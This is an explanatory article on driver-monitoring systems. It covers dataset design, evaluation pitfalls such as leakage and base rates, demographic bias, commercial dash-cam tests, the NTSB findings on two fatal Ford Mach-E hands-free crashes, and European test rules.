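| BATON | 173 | 204.9 hours | Everyday driving | Road and cabin cameras, radar, vehicle signals | When drivers switch assistance on or take over |

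Much of the behaviour in these collections is staged. *AIDE* (2023), which compares earlier datasets, classes the DMD as "induced" rather than naturalistic. For *Synthetic Distracted Driving (SynDD2) dataset for analyzing distracted behaviors* (2022), people sat in the driver's seat and followed audio instructions to perform each distraction. Gül and colleagues had participants climb stairs and listen to stressful music before the "stressed" drive. They scheduled the "drowsy" drives for times when participants said they were tired, but also had them blink slowly and nod on purpose, so the recordings mix real sleepiness with acting. A long, dull drive is a more natural way to induce fatigue. *Multimodal Phenotyping Dataset of Driving Fatigue* (2026) recorded 50 people who each drove a simulator for two hours.

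The drivers in BATON were not acting, but the dataset has no independent ground truth for their state. Its driver-state data are the outputs of another monitoring system, so a network trained on them would learn to copy that system, including its mistakes. The drivers were volunteers who had fitted a recording device to their own cars, and they probably know more about driver assistance than most owners.

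Vicomtech, the research centre that hosts the public *DMD* dataset, says on the dataset's page that it has removed some participants' material after a licence review and no longer publishes the simulator recordings. Anyone who downloads the dataset now cannot exactly reproduce earlier results obtained with the full version.

### How test data leak into training

Suppose a researcher films 30 people for ten minutes when they are alert and ten minutes when they are sleepy, then puts a random fifth of the frames in the test set. Almost every test frame will have a near-identical neighbour in the training set, taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. Each person's shirt, lighting and seat position may also differ between the two sessions. The network can then score well by matching each frame to its session and giving that session's label, without using the eyelids. This is data leakage,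 in which information that would be unavailable in real use raises a model's test score.

A subject-wise split, in which no person appears in both the training and test sets, largely prevents this shortcut. *Keep Your AI-es on the Road* (2020) describes a team that used about 22,500 images of 26 drivers from a competition run by the insurer State Farm. The team first split the images at random and got results that "seemed too good". They then kept all the images of five drivers for testing, which gave more realistic results.

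Recordings of heartbeat or movement have the same problem when researchers cut them into overlapping windows. If a window is *L* samples long and the next one starts *s* samples later, the two share this fraction of their data:

overlap = (L − s) / L

Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues started a new 30-second wristband window every three seconds, so consecutive windows overlapped by 90%. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) measures how much such overlap can affect results, using sensor data from outside driving. With random splits, increasing the step between windows from 2 samples to 100 lowered average precision (the share of a model's answers for each class that are correct) by a median of 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that drop may come from having less training data, because the longer step leaves about a fiftieth as many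 windows.

Gül and colleagues give the clearest comparison between testing on the same drivers and testing on new ones. In their same-driver test, they trained on the first 70% of each recording and tested on the last 15%, with no shared data. In their new-driver test, they divided the 23 people into five groups and tested on each group after training on others. Guessing among the six states would be right about 17% of the time.

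| Input to the network | Accuracy, same drivers | Accuracy, new drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin video | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| Brain and pulse signals | 89.7% | 19.6% |
| Pulse signal alone | 80.7% | 15.7% |
| Pulse signal with its average removed | 47.0% | 31.2% |
| Speed, acceleration and turning | 52.1% | 40.8% |

The strength of the pulse signal depends on how the sensor touches the skin, which differs each time someone puts on the headband. Because every recording had a single label, a network could take the shortcut of identifying the recording from the signal strength and then giving the matching state. When the researchers removed this clue by subtracting each window's average, accuracy on familiar drivers fell by 34 percentage points and accuracy on new drivers doubled.

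The gap in accuracy between the same-driver and new-driver tests seems to overstate how much drivers differ, and therefore how much a personalised system could gain, though Gül and colleagues present it as a measure of both. The same-driver test used the end of a recording whose beginning was in the training set, whereas a personalised system has to work the next day, after the driver has changed clothes and moved the seat. The video result for new drivers also doesn't show the best that cameras can do, because the network received greyscale images only 48 pixels wide.

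A model can still use shortcuts when the data are split by driver. In the same dataset, 28 of the 30 drowsy drives took place at night and none of the other drives did, so a model could detect darkness instead of drowsiness, a problem that can affect any drowsiness study. Night scenes also slowed the simulator's computer, which then logged fewer readings per second, and the researchers had to resample all the data to remove this difference. Adding the height of the sun, the light level, snow and traffic density to a network's vehicle signals raised its F1 score on new drivers from 0.408 to 0.532.

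A network's inputs can also contain the answer. Wang and colleagues found that models could detect a driver taking over from the automation when they were given the driver's steering and pedal inputs. When the researchers withheld those inputs and ended each recording before the takeover began, every model did little better than the base rate. The models had been recognising takeovers already under way, and that ability is of little use for judging whether a driver is ready.

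Testing on a completely different dataset is even stricter, because the cameras, cars and labelling methods change along with the people. The cognitive distraction detector EyeCue was clearly less accurate in such a test. For drowsiness, *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) gives as one reason that the bodily signs differ with the cause of drowsiness. A network trained on sleep-deprived people may therefore miss drowsiness caused by a monotonous road.

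Leakage is hard to detect without access to a study's data. Nakagama, Ishii and Yoshizoe (2025), in *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*, suspect it in some earlier studies, but many of those studies did not release their data. Ahsani and Khalaj used a test set whose drivers and vehicles did not appear in training, which makes their F1 score of 0.82 more believable than many higher ones. But part of their collection of about 800,000 images is proprietary, so other researchers cannot check it.

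### Why a 95% accurate detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose a system checks for drowsiness once a minute, the driver is drowsy in 1% of those minutes, and the system is right 95% of the time whether the driver is drowsy or awake. In 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours of driving, the driver is drowsy for 100 minutes and awake for 9,900. The system gives 95 correct warnings and 495 false ones.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
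|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of drowsy minutes in which the system warns | 95 / 100 = 95% |
| Specificity | Share of awake minutes in which it stays silent | 9,405 / 9,900 = 95% |
| Precision | Share of warnings that are correct | 95 / 590 = 16% |

Only about one warning in six is correct. The system checks a driver 60 times an hour, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so a driver who is awake for the whole hour gets about three false alarms. Overall accuracy does not reflect this, because a system that never warned anyone would be 99% accurate, compared with 95% for this one.

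Precision depends heavily on how common drowsiness is. If drivers were drowsy in 10% of minutes, as might happen late at night, 68% of the same system's warnings would be correct. In a test set with equal numbers of drowsy and awake minutes, the figure would be 95%. Many researchers balance their test sets this way, so the precision and F1 scores they report do not carry over to ordinary driving.

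Engineers would have to raise specificity to about 99% for half of the warnings to be correct at the original 1% rate. An awake driver would then get a false alarm roughly every hour and three-quarters. Engineers could raise specificity by requiring stronger evidence before each warning, but the system would then miss more drowsy drivers or warn them later.

False alarms probably cluster among certain drivers, although the example assumes that they fall evenly on everyone. A driver whose eyelids naturally sit low could get a warning every few minutes, while most others get none. Results from real cars are scarce because nobody labels every minute of an owner's driving. Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 owners. Of those who used the system, 97% had received at least one distraction alert in the previous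 30 days and 37% had received a drowsiness alert. Owners considered some of the alerts false, but a survey cannot establish whether they were right.

Calibration here means that a model's stated probabilities match how often it is correct. (The personal calibration of a gaze tracker is a different procedure.) If a model gives 1,000 windows an 80% probability of drowsiness, the driver should be drowsy in about 800 of them. A model that is well calibrated on its test data can be badly calibrated on the road if drowsiness is less common there. Suppose the driver is drowsy in half of the test windows, and a 95% probability from the model is accurate for that test. If the driver is drowsy in only 1% of windows on the road, the same evidence implies a probability of about 16%. Engineers can correct for this if they know how common drowsiness is on the road.

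Differences between people are harder to correct. Qiu and colleagues found that settings chosen on one part of their data could produce a different balance of errors than intended for the groups on which the model performed worst.

Time to alert is the delay between the start of a behaviour and the warning. Researchers can calculate it only when a warning occurs, so a system that misses nine phone calls and catches the tenth in two seconds has an average delay of two seconds. The average delay is therefore meaningful only alongside the system's sensitivity.

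### Which drivers get the errors

A system that is accurate on average can still perform poorly for some groups of drivers, and researchers often recruit too narrow a range of participants to find out. The 2021 review *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* notes that most studies used participants of one ethnicity or did not report ethnicity. Only 47% of the studies that relied on drivers' visible behaviour included people with glasses, although 66% of Australians report wearing prescription glasses. More recently, *InCarEmo* notes that most datasets of driver fatigue and distraction contain mainly Western participants.

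Ngxande, Tapamo and Burke (2019), in *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms*, trained networks on three widely used image collections. The networks were highly accurate on held-out parts of the same collections but much less accurate on a test set chosen to represent South African drivers. The test set also differed in cameras and recording conditions, so skin tone may explain only part of the drop. The researchers arranged the faces in a grid by visual similarity and marked where the errors fell. This can reveal a group for which the networks perform poorly without assigning people to racial categories.

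ALFIE's *Who does drowsiness detection protect?* describes the broadest of these audits, from November 2026. Catalink, a company in a European-funded project on ethical AI, tested six drowsiness models on about 2,000 images from three public driving datasets. Half of the images showed drowsy drivers. Five people labelled each driver's apparent ethnicity and gender, and whether the driver had glasses or facial hair. Catalink tested each model on the full image and on the face alone, making 12 configurations.

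In every configuration, the highest and lowest F1 scores among ethnic groups differed by 27 to 42 points out of 100. African and Middle Eastern drivers were most often among the groups with the lowest scores. Scores were significantly higher for men than for women in 7 configurations, and significantly lower for people with glasses than for those without in 9. One model missed 31% of drowsy women and 15% of drowsy men, a difference that its overall accuracy did not show.

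Models performed significantly better on bearded drivers in 9 configurations, although a beard does not make tired eyes easier to see. ALFIE attributes this to accidental patterns in the training data, but the audit's own sample may also be a problem. Public driving datasets often contain only a few dozen people, so 2,000 images may show far fewer than 2,000 faces, and a few people who are unusually easy or hard to classify could shift a group's score. The gaps between ethnic groups are large and appear in every model, so they are unlikely to be pure chance, but their exact size is uncertain.

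The audit did not cover age or eye shape. Eye shape matters most for simple detectors that use the eye aspect ratio, the height of the eye opening divided by its width. Suppose one driver's ratio is 0.32 with open eyes and another's is 0.22. A fixed threshold of 0.25 would work for the first driver, but the detector would classify the second driver's eyes as always closed. *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (2026) describes a system that sets the threshold for each driver before the trip. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, but the average does not show how much the system helped the drivers for whom the fixed threshold worked worst.

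Other remedies change the training data. The SynDD2 team chose participants to balance gender, age and ethnicity. *Bias Remediation in Driver Drowsiness Detection systems using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes filling gaps in a dataset with artificial face images, and reports better performance across all population groups. Artificial images are cheaper than recruiting people, but they only include the kinds of variation the image generator has learned, so a fair test still needs real drivers from each group.

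### Virginia Tech's tests of dash cameras

Independent tests of commercial products are rare. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) has tested four cameras that haulage companies fit to their lorries, using a driver who performed set behaviours on a closed track. *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (Camden, Soccolich and colleagues, 2023) compared products from Motive, Samsara and Lytx. VTTI issued a second revision of that report in October 2025, but the tests date from spring 2023. *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing*, published in March 2025, covers a Nauto camera tested in late 2024.

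Motive paid for the first study and Nauto for the second, and each company chose the behaviours to test. VTTI designed the procedures. To imitate texting, for example, the driver alternated between looking at the phone for 2.5 seconds and at the road for one second. In the first study, the driver repeated each behaviour 39 times in daylight, twilight and darkness. The table gives the share of trials in which the driver received the correct warning in the cab.

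| Behaviour | Motive | Samsara | Lytx | Nauto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 95% | 38% | 28% | 100% |
| Texting with the phone held up | 92% | 47% | 18% | 100% |
| Texting with the phone in the lap | 53% | 15% | 8% | 100% |
| Following too closely | 67% | 18% | 28% | 50% |
| Rolling through a stop sign | 77% | 0% | Alert off | 95% |
| No seatbelt | 100% | Alert off | 100% | 100% |

Detection was much worse in low light. Lytx's camera caught 73% of phone calls by day and none in twilight or darkness. Motive's caught 67% of lap texting by day and 40% at night.

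For texting with the phone held up, the average delay was 6.9 seconds for Motive, 7.5 for Samsara and 14.5 for Lytx. At 70 mph, a vehicle covers about 450 metres in 14.5 seconds. Nauto gives 3.6 seconds for its own camera. The delays for phone calls are less certain, because the October 2025 revision gives the same figures for calls and held-up texting. This looks like a copying error, since the revision lists only 7 Lytx warnings for calls, while a 28% success rate over 39 trials means 11. Nauto quotes call delays of 7.5, 5.5 and 21.0 seconds for Motive, Samsara and Lytx from the original 2023 report.

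These results do not show which camera is best. Camden and colleagues did not examine false alarms in depth, and a camera that warned constantly would have scored 100%. Lytx had switched off its stop-sign warning for all customers because it gave too many false alerts. The 2023 test used one driver, a white man with glasses, and the Nauto test also used one. Nauto's camera stayed in one position, while the other three rotated through three positions on the windshield, and position affected some of the results.

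According to FreightWaves' *Samsara awarded $30M over Motive’s marketing claims; Motive beats patent infringement case*, Motive advertised that its camera had successfully alerted drivers 86% of the time, against 21% for Samsara's. Those numbers match the first study's averages across all six behaviours if one also counts alerts that appeared only on the company's online dashboard, which the driver would not have noticed while driving. The averages also include the seatbelt trials, in which Samsara's alert was off. Without the seatbelt trials, they would be about 83% and 26%.

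Fleet Maintenance's *Latest in Motive vs. Samsara legal saga* (2026) reported that an arbitrator later ruled that Motive's claim to be three to four times "more successful, accurate and speedy" than Samsara was literally false. Samsara received $30.3 million in damages, according to TTNews' *Motive Faces $30M Arbitration Loss but Wins ITC Patent Case*, and Motive stopped using the study. The decision is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the arbitrator faulted the tests rather than Motive's use of them.

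### How to judge a published accuracy figure

1. Check whether the test drivers were new to the network. If the researchers do not say that they separated people, assume that they did not. New cars and a different dataset make the result stronger.
2. Find out what the label records. It may be an instruction to act sleepy, a simulator scenario or another person's opinion, rather than the driver's actual state.
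3. Compare the figure with that of a trivial program, such as one that always gives the most common answer or knows only whether it is dark.
4. Look at what counts as one answer. Zaman and colleagues reported 99.6% accuracy on single images. At 30 frames a second, the same error rate would give about seven wrong frames every minute.
5. Use the specificity to calculate false alarms per hour, and a realistic rate of drowsiness or distraction to calculate precision. A paper that reports only overall accuracy does not give enough information for either.
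6. Look for the results of the worst-served group and count the people in it, not the images. A thousand images of five people are still a sample of five.
7. For a commercial product, read the delay together with the share of behaviours missed, and check who paid, who chose the tests and whether anyone counted the false alarms.

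## Deciding when to warn the driver

Even a system that measured gaze perfectly would need a rule for when to warn. Drivers often look away from the road, and nearly all of these glances end harmlessly. A warning rule has to pick out the dangerous ones using little more than how long they last, how often they happen, and how long the driver looks at the road between them. The two fatal Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated exposed weaknesses in one such rule.

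### Time limits and resets

The simplest rule is to alert the driver when a single glance away from the road reaches a set length. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model in both crashes, the limit was 5 seconds. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), the current test protocol of a European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, sets it at 3 to 4 seconds. The EU's legal limits, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), are 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h and above and 6 seconds from 20 km/h up to 50 km/h. At 70 mph, a car covers 94 metres in 3 seconds and 156 metres in 5.

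Some evidence suggests that even 3 seconds is too long. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared just after drivers looked back at the road, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond and crashed more often. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, they took an average of 1.5 seconds and never crashed. NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens recommend glances of no more than 2 seconds.

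A 2-second warning limit would fit this evidence better, but it would also trigger warnings for a driver reading a street name on the map. Drivers who get many pointless warnings may start to ignore them or switch them off. The European Commission tells carmakers to minimise false warnings but sets no maximum rate, so each carmaker has to decide how many to accept.

A limit on single glances also misses a driver who looks away again and again. Someone who types a message in 2-second bursts, with 1-second looks at the road in between, never reaches a 3-second limit but looks away for 10 of the first 14 seconds. A cumulative limit adds such glances together. Euro NCAP sets it at 10 seconds in any 30, though it also accepts other ways of detecting the same behaviour. But a careful driver joining a busy motorway may also build up many seconds of mirror checks. Euro NCAP therefore lets carmakers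 treat driving-related glances differently, and gives no points for warning about them.

Both kinds of limit need a reset rule, which sets how long the driver must look at the road before the count returns to zero. Ford's timer reset after 0.2 seconds. A short reset time spares drivers who keep checking the road from warnings, but a quick glance or a brief error in the gaze estimate can erase several seconds of real distraction from the count.

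Experiments cited by the NTSB suggest that 0.2 seconds is too short. People could detect a sudden hazard in less than half a second of road video when half of the clips contained one. When only 1% of clips contained a hazard, which is still more often than drivers meet a stopped car on a motorway, people missed 57% of the hazards after a brief view.

| | Ford Mach-E (2022) | Euro NCAP (July 2026) | EU rule |
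|---|---|---|---|
| Single glance | 5 seconds | 3 to 4 seconds | 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h and above, 6 seconds from 20 km/h |
| Repeated glances | No limit | 10 seconds in any 30 | No limit |
| What counts as looking away | Anything except the windshield | Listed places, including the centre screen, footwells and mirrors | Places more than 30 degrees below eye level, excluding the area around the windows |
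| What resets the count | 0.2 seconds on the windshield | A look long enough to interpret the road fully | The carmaker decides, but an interruption of 50 milliseconds or less must not |

The NTSB describes the Euro NCAP reset as a 2-second look at the road, citing the October 2025 version of the protocol. The July 2026 version gives no duration for resetting the cumulative count. It uses 2 seconds elsewhere, as the minimum time that more sensitive collision warnings or braking must stay on after a distraction ends. Two seconds is still reasonable for testing the rule, but a carmaker could now argue for a shorter time.

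### Alerts, escalation and lockout

A designer also has to choose what kind of alert to give. If the driver was looking at the instrument cluster when the 5 seconds ran out, the Ford showed a silent message there, then added a chime 3 seconds later if the driver had not looked up. If the driver was looking anywhere else, the message and chime came together. A silent message is less annoying than a chime, and someone looking at the instruments will probably notice it. If they don't, the car travels for 8 seconds, or 250 metres at 70 mph, before it makes a sound. Euro NCAP and the EU rule both require a visual warning together with a sound or a vibration.

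A car can also respond without disturbing the driver. To earn full points from Euro NCAP, it must make its collision warning or automatic braking more sensitive within a second of the driver looking away, so that it acts at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. The driver notices nothing unless the car detects an obstacle. But a car at 70 mph travels only about 6 metres in 0.2 seconds, and the added sensitivity doesn't help if the sensors miss the obstacle.

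A carmaker that offers both warnings and this extra sensitivity may suppress further distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first. A car can therefore score well with Euro NCAP even if it warns a persistently distracted driver only once per journey.

If the driver ignored the chime, the Ford moved on to a continuous sound and a vibration, and then braked. It slowed to 6 mph if the lane lines were visible and no vehicle was ahead, and stopped if the lines were not visible. Euro NCAP allows a car to treat a driver as unresponsive if their gaze does not return within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or if their eyes stay closed for 6 seconds. The car must then start its emergency manoeuvre within 5 seconds after a distinct final warning begins.

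If that final warning begins only when the driver counts as unresponsive, 11 or 12 seconds could pass between the driver looking away and the car slowing down. At 70 mph, the car would travel about 350 metres in that time. A faster sequence would shorten this distance, but each false alarm could leave a slow car in a fast lane.

Escalation does little about a driver who looks up after every alert and then looks away again. A lockout can deal with this by switching off the automation after a set number of alerts, often for the rest of the trip. This gives the driver a reason to avoid alerts, but it works well only if false alerts are rare. Suppose three alerts trigger a lockout and false alerts occur at random. At one false alert an hour, an attentive driver has about a three in four chance of a lockout during a four-hour trip. At one every ten hours, the chance is below 1%. A lockout also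 takes lane centring away from drowsy or drunk drivers, who may need it most.

### The San Antonio crash

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered. The Honda's driver died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries. The road was straight, dry and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at that speed. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid the Honda shortly before the crash.

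Investigators could not establish why the Honda had stopped. Its driver had a blood alcohol concentration of about four times the Texas legal limit, which may have contributed. The Ford's driver told police that he was following directions to a charging station and saw little more of the Honda than "a black thing."

The monitoring system gave the driver two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. Its detailed gaze record covers only the last 5 seconds, with five samples a second. At 74.7 mph, the car travelled 167 metres in those 5 seconds.

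| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Duration | Distance travelled | Ford's timer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 47 m | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m | 0 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 53 m | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m | 0 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 33 m | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m | 0 |

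The driver spent 4 of the 5 seconds looking at the screen, but each look at the road reset the timer long before it reached 5 seconds. The system separately estimated his distraction from the pattern of his gaze over time, and rated him attentive with medium to high confidence.

He had little chance of recognising the danger in such short looks. During the first one, the gap to the Honda shrank from about 120 to 107 metres, so the Honda's image grew by only an eighth, which makes it hard to tell a stopped car from a slow one. The Ford needed roughly 120 metres to stop, including the driver's reaction time. Once the gap was shorter than that, a warning might have led him to swerve or made the impact less severe, but it probably could not have stopped the car in time.

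The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely from the navigation screen. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation. Contributing factors were the failure of the Ford's automation and emergency braking to detect the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane.

### The same glances under the European rules

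Neither European rule applied to this American car. In the last 5 seconds, the driver looked away for a total of 4 seconds, and the longest recorded glance lasted 1.6 seconds. Taken alone, this sequence would not have triggered a Euro NCAP warning for a single glance or for repeated ones, and no recorded glance reached the EU's limit of 3.5 seconds. But the first look at the screen had already begun when the recording started, so it may have lasted longer than the 1.4 seconds recorded.

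The EU result also depends on the carmaker's reset setting. If the carmaker ignored interruptions of up to 0.4 seconds, the three looks at the screen could count as one. Their total would reach 3.5 seconds just 0.7 seconds before the impact, when the Honda was 23 metres away.

Even that assumes the rule covered the screen, because it applies only to places more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level and the gaze record does not include the angle. The NTSB describes the EU warnings as also applying in partial automation, but the European Commission text lets a carmaker switch them off while a Level 2 system with its own appropriate monitoring is active.

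The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. It adds the 4 recorded seconds to the two long looks that triggered the alerts, which each lasted at least 5 and possibly 8 seconds. But the first alert came 29 seconds before the impact, so only about 1 second of the look that triggered it fell within the 30 seconds. The documented total is therefore about 10 to 13 seconds. The true total may be higher, because most of the driver's gaze in that period was not recorded.

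The driver may have reached Euro NCAP's cumulative limit by the second alert, 8 seconds before the impact. If his two long looks away from the road lasted 5 seconds each, they added up to 10 seconds within the previous 26, which is enough to reach the limit. But no detailed gaze record exists for the 16 seconds between the first alert and the start of the second long look. With a 2-second reset, a steady 2-second look at the road during that time would have returned the count to zero.

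Another 3 seconds are missing between the second alert and the start of the detailed record. If the driver spent 2 of them looking steadily at the road, the count would have restarted and reached at most 5 seconds by the impact, so the cumulative rule would have given no warning in the final seconds. If he only glanced up and returned to the map, the count would have continued from the earlier look. The surviving data don't show which happened.

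The limits on a single glance give a clearer result. If the second long look lasted 5 seconds, it began 13 seconds before the impact. Euro NCAP's rule would have required a warning 9 to 10 seconds before the impact. The EU's rule would have required one 9.5 seconds before, if the driver was looking at a place that rule covered. Ford's alert came 8 seconds before the impact. If the look lasted 8 seconds instead, the driver was looking at the instrument cluster when Ford's timer ran out. Euro NCAP treats looking at the cluster as part of driving and awards no points for a warning about it.

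Alerting the Ford's driver a second or two earlier might not have saved the Honda's driver. When the Ford's second alert sounded, the Honda was 267 metres away, more than twice the distance the Ford needed to stop. The Ford's driver must have looked up at least briefly, because the alerts did not escalate. But the Honda would have looked small and almost still, and its image would have taken another 4 seconds to double in size. An alert that continued until he had watched the road for 2 seconds would have given him a better chance of noticing that the gap was closing. That change seems more promising than an earlier alert, although it might not have prevented this crash.

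A lockout after three alerts would not have helped, since the system recorded only two on this trip.

### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 am on 3 March, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the Elantra's driver had stopped to help. The Elantra's driver was getting out, and the Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, when the Ford hit it. Both drivers died. The Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit.

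The Ford's 23-year-old driver had been drinking. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol concentration at the time was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, though nobody recorded when the sample was taken. The monitoring system was not designed to detect impairment.

The monitoring system had given the driver one distraction alert, 26 seconds before the impact. For the last 5 seconds, it recorded her as looking at the front windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a picture taken by the same camera 2 seconds before the crash shows her left hand around a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB says it was probably a phone. She was not on a call or sending an ordinary text message, but investigators never obtained the phone, so they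 could not check whether she was using an app.

The road ahead was visible for at least 160 metres, which gave her about 5 seconds at her speed and would have given her nearly 8 at the speed limit. She may have had less time, because a car ahead of her may have hidden the stopped vehicles until it swerved around them. The Ford's sensors first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before the impact. The detection had a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and automatic braking required a 5.

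The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, which cannabis may have worsened, and distracted, likely by the phone. It linked the distraction to her relying too much on the automation and misusing it. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's decision to let hands-free mode run without the feature that ties cruising speed to the speed limit. Even with that feature on, a driver could set the car to exceed the limit by 20 mph.

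### Why better gaze tracking cannot find the phone

A gaze estimate gives a direction but no distance. If a driver holds up a phone between their eyes and the road, the phone and the road behind it lie in the same direction. Even a tracker with no angular error would output the same direction whether the driver was reading the phone or looking past it.

Investigators tested this in November 2024 at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan. They adjusted the seat and steering wheel of a stationary Mach-E to match the picture from the crash, and had a man hold a phone at the top of the wheel. He looked at the phone and at markers on and just below the windshield, and the investigators recorded which zone the system assigned to each look.

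| Where the driver looked | Phone | Zone assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel | None | Instruments |
| Phone | Upright | Front windshield |
| Phone | Sideways | Front windshield |
| Markers on the windshield | None, upright or sideways | Front windshield |
| Markers below the windshield | None or upright | Instruments |
| Markers below the windshield | Sideways | Instruments, but one marker alternated with front windshield |

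The system correctly separated the windshield from the area just below it in nearly every case, even though its gaze estimates could be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees. It labelled the look at the phone "front windshield" because the phone was in that direction. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it could not capture what was between the wheel and the windshield. The test used one driver, who was three inches taller than the woman in the crash, but the geometry does not depend on height.

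Other evidence could help distinguish a driver looking at a phone from one looking at the road. A second camera near the rear-view mirror could film the driver's hands and the phone. The existing camera might also help, since its picture showed part of the object and the thumb around it. A network trained to recognise hand positions could flag that as suspicious. At night, light from a screen may show on the driver's face.

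The angle between a driver's two lines of sight also indicates how far away they are looking, because the eyes turn inwards to focus on something close. For eyes 6.3 centimetres apart, the angle is about 7 degrees when the driver looks at a phone half a metre away and less than a tenth of a degree when they look at a car 50 metres away. A camera could in principle measure this difference, but it would need to track each eye separately and more accurately than the Ford's system did.

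Eye movements over time can also help distinguish a driver reading a phone from one watching the road. Reading produces a series of small jumps along each line of text. On a bend, a driver watching the road tends to look into the curve, while one looking at a phone keeps their gaze in the same place relative to the car. The Philadelphia crash happened on a long right-hand bend, so checking for this difference might have helped. An impaired driver staring blankly ahead would also keep their gaze fixed, but a warning would be appropriate for them too.

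The European rules only partly address this problem. The EU rule does not limit glances at the windshield. Euro NCAP tests several phone positions, including some on the upper part of the wheel and some in front of the windshield. But it excludes the central part of the driver's view through the windshield, so a car could earn full marks without detecting a phone held directly in line with the road.

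### The recommendations and Ford's response

The NTSB concluded that Ford's system does not effectively reduce distraction, because brief looks at the road reset its timer, and that it would have let the Philadelphia driver use her phone without an alert. The NTSB's criticism also extends beyond Ford. It considers Ford's combination of a camera and a steering-wheel sensor better than a steering-wheel sensor alone, and notes that two US organisations that rate partial automation had scored BlueCruise well against its rivals.

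It asked Ford to change the monitoring systems in its new vehicles in three ways:

- Warn drivers about short glances that add up over a longer period.
- Distinguish a real look at the road from a look at an object in front of it, such as a phone.
- Time the first and later alerts to keep eyes-off-road time as short as possible, and use more than one kind of signal.

Under a separate recommendation, Ford would keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active and limit speeding according to traffic and road complexity. At the time of the crashes, drivers could switch the braking off and still drive hands-free, although neither driver involved had done so.

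The NTSB asked NHTSA to require the same three monitoring abilities in all new Level 2 cars, along with better recording and reporting of crashes. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing partial automation. These should include ways to keep drivers involved, because monitoring deals with inattention only after it has begun. One approach is to let the driver share the steering with the car, but this works only in hands-on mode.

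The recommendations set no time limits, so a carmaker could add a cumulative warning but set its threshold so high, or its reset time so short, that the San Antonio driver would have received no further alert. The requirement to recognise a phone in the line of sight is harder to meet in name only, because investigators could repeat the Dearborn test.

The NTSB published the recommendations together with its report, so the report contains no formal reply from Ford, but it does include explanations Ford gave during the investigation. Ford said that when an alert begins while the driver is looking far from the road, such as at the floor, the system requires a longer look at the road to reset the timer. It added that such cases are unusual.

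Ford also suggested that a sudden loss of power had prevented the San Antonio car's automation computer from saving its data, which should have included images of the road ahead. But police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so it still had some power. Investigators never found out why the computer failed to save the data.

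## Testing a car against legal and rating requirements

The NTSB can only recommend changes. Regulators set legal requirements, and bodies that publish safety ratings for car buyers put commercial pressure on carmakers. In the EU, a carmaker cannot sell a new model until an approval authority accepts it, normally after a technical service (a test laboratory) has examined the car and its paperwork. In the US, carmakers certify their own cars.

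Two EU rules cover driver monitoring in nearly all new cars. Drowsiness warnings became compulsory for new models in July 2022 and for every new car two years later. Distraction warnings became compulsory for new models in July 2024. Europalov, a Norwegian service that tracks EU law, gives 7 July 2026 as the date they became compulsory for all new cars.

### The EU drowsiness test

The European Commission's drowsiness rule, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), leaves most of the testing to the carmaker, because no fixed set of manoeuvres or programmable machine can fully reproduce a tired driver. The carmaker needs data from at least ten people who became sleepy at the wheel, in a simulator or on a road with a safety backup, such as a second driver with their own pedals. The participants must not include anyone who helped develop the system.

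The participants rate their own sleepiness on the KSS about every five minutes. The system must warn them by level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may do so at 7. A warning counts as a hit if the rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher. A rise to 8 or 9 without a warning normally counts as a miss, but a later rating can cancel it. For example, the carmaker excludes a sequence of 7, 8 and 6 as unreliable.

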